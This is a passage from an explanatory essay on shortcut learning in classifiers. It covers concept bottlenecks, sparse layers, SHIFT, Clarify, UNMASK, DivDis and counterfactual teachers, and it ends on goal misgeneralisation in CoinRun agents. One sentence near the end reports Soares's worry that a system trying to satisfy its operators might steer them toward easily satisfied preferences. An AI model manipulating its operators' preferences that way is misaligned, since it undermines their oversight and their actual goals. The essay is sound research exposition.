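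The bottleneck helped because species share concepts. Many species have black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds, and the background predicted them poorly. Even so, the bottleneck models made at least twice as many errors on the altered photographs as on the originals, of which they misidentified 19.9% to 24.3%. Koh and colleagues also warn that an arbitrary set of concepts wouldn't necessarily help.

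If a tank detector's concepts were "tracks", "turret" and "gun barrel", all three would be present in every bright training photograph and absent from every dim one. The unit for each concept could therefore learn brightness and still match its labels perfectly.

### Names given after training

People can also name features that the network has already learned, which saves them from labelling every example, but there are too many features to read. A classifier's last layer computes a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers, and in a standard image network this sum has 2,048 terms for each class.

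Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the features but replace the last layer with one that uses far fewer of them. They choose the weights β to minimise

prediction error + λ [ (1 − α) · ½ Σ βⱼ² + α Σ |βⱼ| ]

The term with absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class can be enough. The sparse layer that Wong and colleagues chose for further tests scored 72.2%, versus 74.0% for the original dense layer.

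Reading only the largest weights of the dense layer gives a misleading picture, though it would be simpler. The dense layer scored 58.5% with only its ten largest weights per class, and still scored 55.2% with those ten removed. The sparse layer scored 69.8% with only its top ten and 10.8% without them, so a person who reads those ten sees most of what its predictions depend on.

Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could understand the features. They showed untrained annotators the pictures and weights of five features that the network used for a class, but not the name of the class. The annotators had to pick which of three photographs the network would match most strongly to that class. Over about 1,000 tasks, they were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one. Guessing would give 33%.

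In another study, annotators named the features themselves. They looked at photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, described any pattern the photographs shared, and marked it as part of the object or its surroundings. Wong and colleagues checked some of these descriptions by editing other photographs. Adding a chain-link fence made the network predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel".

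They also examined a toxic-comment classifier that engineers had already tried to repair. An earlier version treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. A sparse layer revealed that the repair had reversed this shortcut without removing it, so the same words now counted as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments that the repaired version had classified correctly changed the answer to "not toxic" in 74.4% of cases with the sparse layer and 62.2% with the original dense layer.

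Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, look for readable features throughout a language model, not only in the layer before the answer. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each internal state x of the language model as a sum with few active terms:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature, fᵢ(x) measures how active it is, and b is a constant. The last term, ε(x), is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Their method for removing shortcuts, called SHIFT, then works as follows:

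1. Train a classifier on top of the language model in the ordinary way.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on the source data would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with a large effect.
3. Have a person read the passages that activate each of these features most, along with the words whose probability the feature changes most, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
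4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same source data.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on short biographies. The source data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier used Pythia-70M, a small language model. Step 2 left 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They then measured accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses:

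| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Profession, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SHIFT | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After switching off 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The first classifier mainly detected gender. Switching off the features reduced its accuracy on gender almost to chance. Further training on the same biased data then helped, presumably because the classifier could no longer use gender to match the labels.

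For comparison, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, and switched those off instead. Accuracy on profession was again 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%. Human judgement therefore did at least as well as a selection that used labels SHIFT doesn't need. However, the researchers made the judgements themselves, having set up the shortcut and knowing it was gender. The test also involved only two professions and a language model far smaller than those in common use.

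### Suggesting shortcuts in sentences or code

Programmers can avoid reading a list of features if somebody can describe the classifier's mistake. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, built a web interface for this. (Yoonho Lee also led the work on DivDis.) It works in four steps:

1. The user looks at held-out photographs from one class, with those the classifier got right on one side and those it got wrong on the other.
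2. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."
3. CLIP, which can compare images with text, scores how well each photograph matches the phrase. The interface shows how well these scores separate the errors from the correct answers, and the user can try another phrase.
4. The program divides the training photographs of that class into those that match the phrase, D₁, and those that don't, D₂. It then retrains the last layer to minimise max(L(D₁), L(D₂)), so that doing well on one part can't make up for doing badly on the other.

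Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people who had some programming experience but were not experts in machine learning. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. These are the worst-group accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4 | 31.1 |
| Ordinary training with equal weight for each class | 48.6 | 65.8 |
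| Clarify, average user | 69.8 | 83.7 |
| Clarify, best user | 82.5 | 88.8 |
| Group DRO, with labels for the shortcut | 81.3 | 89.2 |

Lee and colleagues report an average gain of 17.1%, but the gain depends heavily on the comparison. On Waterbirds, the gain over ordinary training was 6.4 points, and average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. On CelebA, the gain over ordinary training was 52.6 points, but weighting the classes equally was enough to achieve more than half of it.

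The user scores are also optimistic, because they count only each person's best phrase. Choosing that phrase by worst-group accuracy requires the labels that Clarify is supposed to make unnecessary. Some users wrote phrases that were too general, or noticed only large, obvious objects. But others found that the classifier often made mistakes on "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair in CelebA, a problem the researchers hadn't known about.

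The researchers also used Clarify on ImageNet themselves and found 31 weaknesses. For example, a classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult groups from 21.1% to 28.7%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, designed for text classifiers, replaces the user with a language model:

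1. The language model reads batches of training texts without their labels. It proposes patterns that shouldn't matter to the task, and writes each one as a description and a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Programs and a second language model correct faulty code and remove duplicates.
3. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular label, provided the result holds on a separate part of the sample.
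4. Among texts that contain the pattern but have a different label, the program checks whether the classifier still predicts the associated label unusually often.
5. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern but keep their meaning. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another model checks the meaning. The classifier counts as depending on the pattern if the probability it gives to the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

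The language model proposed 625 patterns for MNLI, where a classifier judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It proposed 1,695 for CivilComments, a collection of comments labelled as toxic or not. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten highest-scoring patterns for each task and tested them on classifiers built from two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They used only BERT for film reviews.

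| Task | Patterns tested with edits | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| CivilComments | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 8 | 0 | not tested |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 5 | 0 | not tested |

On MNLI, the confirmed patterns included shortcuts that researchers already knew about. Both classifiers were more likely to predict that one sentence implied the other when the two shared many words, and to predict contradiction when they saw words such as "not". The pattern most strongly linked to a label in the data was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It failed the test for both classifiers, possibly because it occurred in only 1% of contradictions. Removing it still lowered the predicted probability by an average of 7.4 points.

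UNMASK can also use the confirmed patterns to repair a classifier. It runs each pattern's code on the training data to sort the texts into groups, then gives each group equal weight when it retrains the last layer. On CivilComments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study that used groups labelled by hand reached 70.1%.

But a classifier can depend on a pattern that people want it to use. On CivilComments, derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, and removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 66 points. UNMASK lists these words as a shortcut, although most people would want a toxicity classifier to use insults. So a person still has to decide which of the listed patterns to remove.

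### When the name does not match the feature

A wrong name can be worse than no name, because it may lead a programmer to reject the wrong feature or keep a shortcut. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the concepts in trained bottleneck models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. One possible reason is the way Koh and colleagues labelled the birds. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having them, even when the wings were hidden. For crows with hidden wings, the "black wings" unit could match the label only by using something else, such as the shape of the head.

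Testing a unit on held-out images may not reveal this problem. The bird units had an average error of only about 3%, but Koh and colleagues acknowledge that held-out data can contain the same misleading correlations as the training data.

Names given after training have a similar weakness. If the photographs that most activate a unit are all bright and show tanks, a person could call the unit "tank" or "sunshine". Wong and colleagues reduced this risk by showing photographs from two classes, because photographs from one class share many properties. Marks and colleagues took their passages from The Pile, a large general collection of text, instead of the biographies. In both cases, people could see the feature in examples where other properties varied.

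UNMASK's names can be wrong too. The pattern called "contradictory absolute terms" matches whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", whether or not the sentences contradict each other. This kind of error is easier to find than a wrong name for a unit in a network, because anyone who reads the pattern's code can see it.

### Split, merged, leaking and missing concepts

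One idea may be spread over several features. Three of UNMASK's ten MNLI patterns were versions of word overlap, even though the program had removed duplicates more than once. If a programmer strikes out one version, the classifier can still use the others. SHIFT's 55 irrelevant features suggest that gender was also spread over several features.

The opposite problem is that one unit may respond to several ideas. When Marks and colleagues tried to apply SHIFT to the language model's own units, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 units to switch off, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%. Sparse autoencoders therefore make merged ideas easier to separate, and crowdworkers rated the autoencoders' features as significantly easier to interpret than ordinary units.

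A concept score can also carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose the "tank" unit gives 0.9 for bright tanks and 0.7 for dim ones. Both scores mean "yes", but the next part of the network can use the difference to infer brightness. Training both parts of a bottleneck model at once can encourage this, because any useful information in the scores lowers the label loss. Training them independently discourages it, because f is trained only on true concept labels and can't learn to use such differences.

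The results of Koh and colleagues are consistent with such leakage. On birds, training both parts together gave a label error of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for training them independently, with about the same concept error. When they gave the concept labels very little weight in the X-ray task, replacing predicted concepts with the true ones made the final answers slightly worse, so the second part must have been using the scores for something other than the named concepts. Independent training avoids most of this leakage but may be somewhat less accurate.

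The list may also leave out something important. This was not a problem for the X-rays, where the bottleneck models were as accurate as an ordinary network. Doctors define the X-ray grades partly by the listed concepts. On birds, even the best bottleneck model had a higher error than the ordinary network's 17.5%, and missing concepts may explain part of the gap. Engineers can compensate by adding a direct connection from the image to the answer, but this may let the shortcut back in. A tank detector could use brightness through the new connection and ignore "turret".

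The other designs miss concepts as well. On CivilComments, UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that people had labelled, but missed "male" and "female". UNMASK also can't find shortcuts such as topic or style, which are hard to express in a line of code. Sparse autoencoder features failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variation in the language model's internal states, and a shortcut in that part would never appear on the list.

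### Which designs work under complete correlation?

Some of these designs need examples that break the correlation, and others don't.

| Design | Who supplies the names | Under complete correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | experts, before training | helps if the concepts also occur without the shortcut |
| Sparse linear layer | annotators, after training | possible, but untested |
| SHIFT | a person who reads example texts | worked in one test |
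| Clarify | a user who sees the errors | fails |
| UNMASK | a language model | may detect the shortcut, but can't repair the classifier |

Clarify fails because a brightness detector makes no errors on held-out photographs, so users would have nothing to describe. Labelled photographs from the field would reveal the errors, and a user might then write "dim light". But every training photograph of a tank is bright, so there would be no dim photographs of tanks to give more weight in retraining.

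UNMASK has trouble with perfect shortcuts at several steps. One of its optional filters discards any pattern that covers nearly all the examples of a class, because such a pattern is probably part of the class's definition. The filter would therefore discard a perfect shortcut, which covers all of them. Step 4 also needs texts that have the pattern or its usual label but not both, and with a perfect shortcut there are none. If engineers skipped both checks, the edited texts could still show that the classifier depends on the pattern, but the repair would fail because some of the groups it has to balance would be empty. Engineers could perhaps fill those groups with edited texts, but Ravuru and Srivastava did not test this.

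With a sparse linear layer, a programmer could delete the brightness feature and refit the weights on the same photographs. The new layer would have to match the labels using the remaining features. This works only if the earlier layers have a feature for tanks and the programmer finds every feature that tracks brightness. The first sparse layer may not include the tank feature, since brightness alone would match the labels. The programmer would then have to keep deleting features and refitting until the tank feature appeared.

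SHIFT worked on the biographies because Pythia-70M had features that distinguished professors from nurses without relying on gender. It had presumably learned them from ordinary text, which includes male nurses and female professors. Marks and colleagues also tried a kind of concept bottleneck on the same biographies, in which the classifier received only measures of how closely each text matched a set of concepts. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.7%, well above the original 24.4% but below SHIFT's 76.0%. For photographs, CLIP's earlier training might likewise supply the missing examples.

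## How do programmers tell the candidates apart and choose?

Once a system has several candidates, whether heads or named features, the programmers still have to work out which one they meant. The system can ask them for a label, a comparison of pictures, or a reason.

| What the person sees | What the person answers | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph on which the candidates disagree | its correct label | unlabelled target data |
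| The two photographs on which two candidates differ most | which candidate is right | unlabelled target data |
| A heat map for each head, marking the parts of a photograph that affect its answer | which map covers the right thing | a program that draws the maps |
| A photograph beside an altered copy that changes the classifier's answer | whether the correct label has changed too | an image generator |
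| A misclassified case beside a similar earlier one | the correct label, and a feature that separates the two | detectors for the features people name |

### Labelling disagreement examples

DivDis asks for labels. For each unlabelled target image x, the program adds up the differences between the heads' predictions:

D(x) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|

The method ranks the images by the total difference between the heads' predictions, requests labels for the top m, and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. If one head gives a dim tank a 95% chance of being a tank and the other gives it 5%, the difference is 0.90. For a bright tank with 99% and 97%, the difference is 0.02, so the dim tank ranks higher.

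With more heads, the images that divide them most evenly have the largest total and rank highest. If ten confident heads split five to five, 25 pairs disagree, while a split of nine to one gives only nine. But the program chooses all m images at once, and they may all separate the heads in the same way. Suppose the heads are "tank", "bright", "tank and bright" and "tank or bright". Dim tanks and bright, empty fields both produce four disagreeing pairs. If the top images all happen to be dim tanks, "tank" and "tank or bright" will fit the labels equally well.

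A program can avoid this by choosing each image after seeing the previous label. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) does this for people choosing among many ready-made classifiers. After each label, its method, CODA, updates its estimate of which classifier is best and chooses the next image based on how the classifiers agree and disagree. On 26 benchmark tasks, CODA reduced labelling effort by upwards of 70% compared with the previous best method.

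Lee and colleagues normally use 16 labels to choose between two heads. On the pictures that joined a digit to a car or truck, one label was enough, but they needed about 32 when they picked the images at random. Picking at random does, however, let people label the images before anyone trains the heads.

On Waterbirds-CC and a similar version of CelebA, DivDis with four target labels did better than two other methods did with 128. One added the labelled images to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain the last layer. The comparison favours DivDis somewhat, because its heads had already learned from unlabelled target images, which the other methods did not use. But it also shows that a few labels can be enough to pick out an already trained tank detector, even though they would be far too few to train one.

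For randomly picked images, Lee and colleagues prove that

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. If the tank head is perfect and the brightness head is wrong on 10% of target images, Δ is 0.1, and 95% confidence takes 877 labels. With ten heads and the same gap it takes 1,199, so the gap matters far more than the number of heads. The formula allows for the worst case, and the tank example is easier. Any 29 random photographs have a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement example, and one correct label for it settles the matter.

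### Two extreme images, or a heat map

In Aligned AI's re-creation of the tank story, the person compared the candidates directly. After their algorithm produced a second candidate besides brightness, Leask and colleagues searched the unlabelled images for those that the first classifier most strongly classified as tanks and the second as forests, and the reverse. They report that the two most extreme images were enough to show which candidate was right.

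A person learns more from seeing a picture of a sunny wood beside one of a dimly lit tank than from labelling either picture, because the contrast suggests what each candidate detects. But if the wood has snow on the ground and the tank doesn't, the person may wrongly think that the first candidate detects snow. Showing several images from each side would make that mistake less likely.

This company demonstration is only weak evidence about how well the approach works in general, because the details of the method haven't been published. The researchers also knew what difference to look for, because they had put the brightness shortcut into the data themselves.

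Programmers can use heat maps to choose between heads without target labels. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of an image most relevant to a head's answer, to a source picture of a digit joined to a vehicle. Both heads gave the same label, but one map covered the digit and the other the vehicle. A programmer who wants a vehicle classifier can use that one picture to choose the right head. If people have already outlined the objects, a program could compare the maps with the outlines instead.

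That example was easy because the digit and the vehicle occupied separate halves of the picture. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, point out that heat maps can miss a classifier's reliance on size, position or colour, and can't mark the absence of something. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) notes a similar limit in a method that looks for concepts by cutting images into segments, which would find a tag printed on the image but not blur. Brightness, like blur, is everywhere in the photograph, so the heat map for a brightness detector might well cover the tank.

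### An original beside its altered copy

Bender and colleagues had people judge altered images. In their method, a "teacher", who may be a person or a program, corrects a single classifier:

1. A generator changes a labelled image, as little as possible, until the classifier's answer changes.
2. The teacher compares the original with the copy and judges whether the feature that determines the class has changed.
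3. If it hasn't, the program adds the copy to the training data with the original label.
4. The program retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

If the classifier detects brightness, the generator could change the classifier's output from "tank" to "no tank" by darkening a photograph. The teacher sees that the tank is still there, and the copy joins the training data as a photograph of a dim tank, which the source data lacked. The teacher doesn't need to have thought of brightness beforehand, and the system doesn't need a second candidate. Bender and colleagues report that the method still works when the correlation is complete.

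They compared four teachers on artificial images of a square on a plain background. The square's brightness determined the class, and the background's brightness was the shortcut. The correlation between the shortcut and the class was moderate, at 0.6 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The human teacher used a simple screen to keep or discard each copy. The "oracle" was a network trained on data without the shortcut, the "mask" teacher was a program that knew which pixels mattered, and the random teacher kept or discarded copies by chance.

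After one round, the oracle had improved the classifier most. The human and mask teachers also improved it, but the random teacher reduced its accuracy to chance, so the gains came from the teachers' judgements rather than from the extra images alone. However, this was the only dataset with a human teacher, and a grey square is much easier to judge than most things people want to classify.

The oracle supplied the answers in the main experiments. With a correlation of 0.96 and 1,000 images, average accuracy across the four groups rose from 51.1% to 94.5% on the squares. On microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries, it rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. The classifier had relied on the size of the follicle, while biologists determine its stage from the layers of cells around the egg, which a human teacher would have to know. Bender and colleagues say that human feedback becomes impractical for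 thousands of images, and an oracle requires data without the shortcut, which programmers could instead use to train the classifier.

The generator matters as much as the teacher. If it changes the tank along with the light, the teacher can't give a clear answer. On tissue images from Camelyon17, Bender and colleagues' generator raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%. None of the three other generators they tried improved accuracy, and two lowered it.

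Programmers choose which version of the classifier to keep by its "feedback accuracy", the share of altered copies that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. According to *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which introduced the method, the classifier's decisions should become more and more like the teacher's, and this score should approach 1. A high score therefore shows agreement with the teacher. For example, a technician who wrongly sorted follicles by size would train the classifier to do the same and then give it a perfect score.

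### How many answers does a choice take?

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list, so choosing among K candidates takes at least log₂ K answers, or one for two candidates and four for ten. To reach this minimum, the system needs images that divide the remaining candidates evenly. If each image separates only one candidate from the rest, ten candidates can take nine questions.

People also make mistakes. Suppose a person gives the wrong label 10% of the time, and the system asks about several disagreement examples and goes with the majority:

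| Answers per choice between two options | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 7 | 0.3% |

Ten candidates require four such choices. Collecting three answers per choice takes 12 answers in total and leaves about an 11% chance of ending up with the wrong candidate. Collecting five per choice takes 20 and lowers that chance to 3.4%. More efficient schemes could use fewer answers, but near certainty would still take at least seven, because each answer carries only about 0.53 bits of information at this error rate.

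These figures assume that the mistakes are independent. Showing one person the same photograph five times would probably produce the same mistake five times, so the system should use different photographs, different people, or both.

The cost rises further when the candidates rarely disagree. The table shows how many random target images people would have to label, on average, to obtain five disagreement examples for two candidates:

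| Mix rate | Random labels for five disagreement examples | Disagreement examples among 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 500 |
| 10% | 50 | 100 |
| 1% | 500 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 1 |

A system that finds the disagreements itself needs only five labels in every row except the last, where it would have to show the only suitable photograph to five people. This assumes that the heads make no errors. Suppose the mix rate is 1%, and each head also makes random errors on 5% of images. The heads then disagree on about 10% of images, but only one in eleven of those disagreements comes from the difference between "tank" and "bright", and the rest come from random errors. Ranking by confidence helps if the heads are less confident when they make errors. Otherwise, most of the labels reveal little about which concept is right, which is a good reason to ask for more than one.

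### Naming the feature that separates two cases

A label records that a photograph contains a tank, but not which features identify the tank. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, NeurIPS 2018) describes a method that lets a person also give a reason. In each round, the system classifies a new case and names an earlier case that it treats as similar. If the answer is wrong, the person gives the correct label and a feature that separates the two cases. For example, the system classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it is similar to a horse, and the person replies that a seahorse is a fish and lives in water.

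The theory assumes that the cases fall into m groups, such as land mammals and bony fish. Every case in a group has the same label, and each pair of groups with different labels has a single feature that separates them. The person needs to name only the feature that separates the two groups in question, so they can name living in water for land mammals and bony fish, even though it doesn't separate all mammals from all fish.

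The learner keeps a list of rules, each with a label and some conditions. When a rule wrongly covers a new case, the learner adds a condition that excludes it. When no rule applies, the learner gives a default label, and if that label is wrong, it starts a new rule with the feature the person named. Each of the m groups leads to at most one rule. A rule has at most m conditions, because each added condition excludes at least one whole group. Every mistake adds one condition, so the learner makes at most m² mistakes.

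With ten groups (m = 10), the limit is 100 mistakes, and in the worst case the learner makes at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2, or 36. If the person uses only k different features, the limit is km. Neither limit depends on how many features the person could have named, so that number can be infinite. The KWIK guarantees, by contrast, weaken as the learner considers a wider range of rules.

This kind of answer can resolve the tank problem using the source data alone. Suppose the learner has seen a photograph of a dim, empty wood and then mislabels a bright photograph of a tank as an empty wood. The tank's tracks and the brightness both distinguish the two photographs. A person who wants a tank detector will name the tracks, so the learner gets the right rule after one mistake, without ever seeing a dim tank. But it must already be able to detect tracks, so an ordinary image network would first need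 named features like those concept bottlenecks provide.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on 101 animals in seven classes, described by 21 features. In the run they show, it made 14 mistakes before classifying every animal correctly. No person took part; a program picked a separating feature at random each time. On the tank photographs, such a program might just as easily have picked brightness.

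People may also give bad reasons. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) allows for up to e answers that violate the feedback protocol. Its learner deletes any rule that reaches m conditions, where m is the number of groups, because a rule built from correct answers never needs that many. The learner makes at most m(m − 1) + me mistakes, or 140 for ten groups and five bad answers. The previous algorithm's limit grew with the square of the number of bad answers.

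Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, drop the assumption about groups and consider any class of possible teachers, where a teacher specifies all the labels and reasons a person would give. If the real person matches a teacher in the class, they can calculate the lowest limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee. In one constructed example, that limit is one mistake, whereas a learner that receives only labels can be forced to make infinitely many. But if the person doesn't match any teacher in the class, no algorithm can guarantee in general that the learner will eventually do about as well as the best teacher in it. Realizability, the assumption that the person matches a teacher in the class, is therefore stronger here because it has to cover people's reasons as well as their labels.

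### Choosing from a bad list

DivDis always returns the head with the highest score, even if all the heads are wrong. With two heads, as with a KWIK learner that has only two hypotheses, a single label can't show that both are wrong, because one of them always matches it, but sixteen labels might. If one head were exactly right and the person erred 10% of the time, that head would match 10 or fewer of the 16 labels only about 0.3% of the time. A result of 10 to 6 is therefore good evidence that neither head has the intended feature, and the system should report this instead of choosing a head.

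Both heads may also make the same mistake, such as calling tractors tanks, and a system that asks only about disagreements won't detect it. Programmers can check for such mistakes by labelling a random sample of the images on which the heads agree. A sample of 29 gives them a 95% chance of catching a mistake that affects a tenth of those images.

Lee and colleagues' test on chest X-rays suggests how a choice can fall short in practice. They trained two heads to separate signs of a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors use to treat it, then used 16 labels to pick one. Among patients without a drain, an ordinarily trained classifier ranked an image with the disease above one without it 71.7% of the time, and the chosen head did so 73.7% of the time. Among patients with a drain, both did so about 90% of the time. The remaining gap could mean that both heads still relied on the drain, or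 that untreated cases are harder to recognise.

A list of named concepts can fail in a similar way. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) describes a method that explains a classifier's errors with concepts from a fixed list. It reports that when the concept responsible for an error is missing from the list, the method returns others that resemble it or occur alongside it. These are useful hints if the programmer knows the list is incomplete, but a programmer who takes them literally could remove a classifier's reliance on "gravel road" when its real shortcut was dust.

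The intended concept may also combine two candidates. Programmers who mean "tank and bright" will answer "no" to both a dim tank and a bright, empty field. The first answer supports "bright" and the second supports "tank", so a system that asks only one of these questions will pick whichever head the answer supports. If it asks both, it can recognise that two "no" answers mean "tank and bright" and two "yes" answers mean "tank or bright", but it then has to build the combined rule instead of choosing a head. Leask and colleagues' pair of extreme images helps here because it includes one disagreement in each direction, provided that the person can answer "neither".

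### From one answer to a general rule

A person who labels a dim photograph of a tank judges only that photograph, but the system uses the label to choose a rule for every future photograph. The person would give the same label even if the head that output "yes" detected any large man-made object. The label shows that this head does better than the "bright" head on one image, but not whether it would mistake trucks or barns for tanks.

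Extreme images widen the gap. The photograph that two heads disagree on most will probably show a tank in full view, because a tank detector is most confident about such images. The system can't learn from the programmers' answer whether a gun barrel behind a bush counts. Asking for a reason narrows the gap only if the reason applies to the whole group. "This one has a puddle" may separate two photographs but still be useless as a rule. A more cautious system could show the programmers twenty photographs sorted by the chosen head and ask whether they accept all the results.

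Programmers may also want the classifier to detect different things. One may count armoured ambulances as tanks because they look like tanks from a distance, and another may exclude them because they carry no gun. A majority vote treats the minority's answers as errors, and asking more people won't resolve the disagreement.

A system could distinguish the two situations by checking which photographs split the vote. If five people each err 10% of the time, they will split three to two on about 8% of photographs, whatever the photographs show. If the system showed them two photographs of ambulances, they would split on both by chance less than 1% of the time. Repeated splits on one kind of photograph therefore suggest that the programmers mean different things by "tank" and need to settle on a meaning. Soares lists conflicting preferences among the philosophical questions that his approach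 leaves open.

### Which ambiguity should come first?

Soares worried that a system might spend two weeks asking about wind and elevation before it asked whether happy people need brains. He suggested studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, looking for a compact criterion for identifying the important ambiguities, or giving the system a model of its operators.

DivDis ranks scenes by how many pairs of candidate rules disagree about them. Suppose four rules fit the training scenes: happy-looking human shapes are valuable always, only in still air, only on low ground, or only if they have brains. A happy person on a windy mountain is valuable under two rules and not under the other two, so four pairs disagree. A mindless doll in a calm valley is valuable under every rule except the brain rule, so three pairs disagree. The system would therefore ask about wind and elevation first,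 as Soares feared.

But it would ask only once, because the programmers' answer that the person on the mountain is valuable eliminates both the wind rule and the elevation rule. The next question is about the doll. If there were a hundred irrelevant conditions instead of two, repeatedly halving the list would remove them in about seven questions. A single "yes" about a scene that was unusual in all hundred ways could remove them at once. So a system can resolve many irrelevant ambiguities quickly by combining them, and the two weeks are wasted because it asks about each one separately.

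The more serious problem arises if the data contains no dolls. The brain rule and the simplest rule then give the same label to every scene, so the system has no disagreement to ask programmers about. A person or a generator has to add a scene with a doll.

Ordering the questions by simplicity doesn't help, because wind and elevation are much easier to describe than a brain. Another criterion is to multiply the share of scenes that an ambiguity affects by the chance that people care about it. With invented but plausible numbers:

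| Ambiguity | Share of scenes affected | Chance that people care | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| Elevation | 20% | 0.1% | 0.0002 |
| Brains | 0.01% | 99% | 0.0001 |

Brains still come last because dolls are so rare, even though the system puts the probability that brains matter close to 1. They come first only if a mistake about brains is more than about five times as bad as a mistake about wind, or if dolls become common, as they would if the system started building them. This criterion depends on estimates of harm that aren't in the labels.

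A system with a model of its operators could instead ask the question whose answer it is least able to predict. With the same numbers, a question about wind would provide about 0.01 bits of information and one about brains about 0.08, so the system would ask about brains first. Language models could probably make such predictions, though the one in UNMASK listed insults among the patterns that shouldn't matter to a toxicity classifier. This criterion also fails when the system is confident in a wrong prediction. If it were certain that people didn't care about brains, it would calculate that asking about them provides no information.

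Soares adds that every question affects the people who answer it. A system that tries to satisfy its operators could therefore favour questions that push the operators towards easily satisfied preferences.

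## Does the remedy carry over to systems that act?

A classifier only outputs labels, but an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, takes a series of actions. Programmers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Several goals can fit the same rewards, just as several features can fit the same labels.

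The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin without touching monsters or lava. The coin is normally at the right end, so an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to get the coin or to go right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained on such levels and were then tested with the coin in random places. They still ran skilfully to the right end and often missed the coin, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was correct, because the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin.

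Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define the problem in terms of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let R be the intended reward and R′ another one, and let π(R) be a policy that earns as much of R as possible. An agent with policy π has misgeneralised if

- in the training levels, π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)
- in the new levels, π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) and π(R) differ

R′ corresponds to brightness in the tank detector example, but agents add two difficulties. An ordinary agent has a policy and may have no separate representation of its goal, so programmers may have no list of candidate goals to inspect. An agent's actions also affect which situations it meets, whereas a tank detector receives the same photographs whatever it answers. For example, an agent that always runs to the right may never see a coin on a ledge behind it.

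What the agent sees matters because unlabelled data determine which candidate features a system can find. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of images that show the same digit twice, one above the other. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of either digit would also predict the label. Only images that combine different digits give a system reason to divide the picture into top and bottom. An agent whose habits keep it away from situations where two goals differ may likewise never separate those goals.

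### The CoinRun experiment

The paper's five authors, two of them from Aligned AI, dealt with the missing list by learning reward functions from images of the game:

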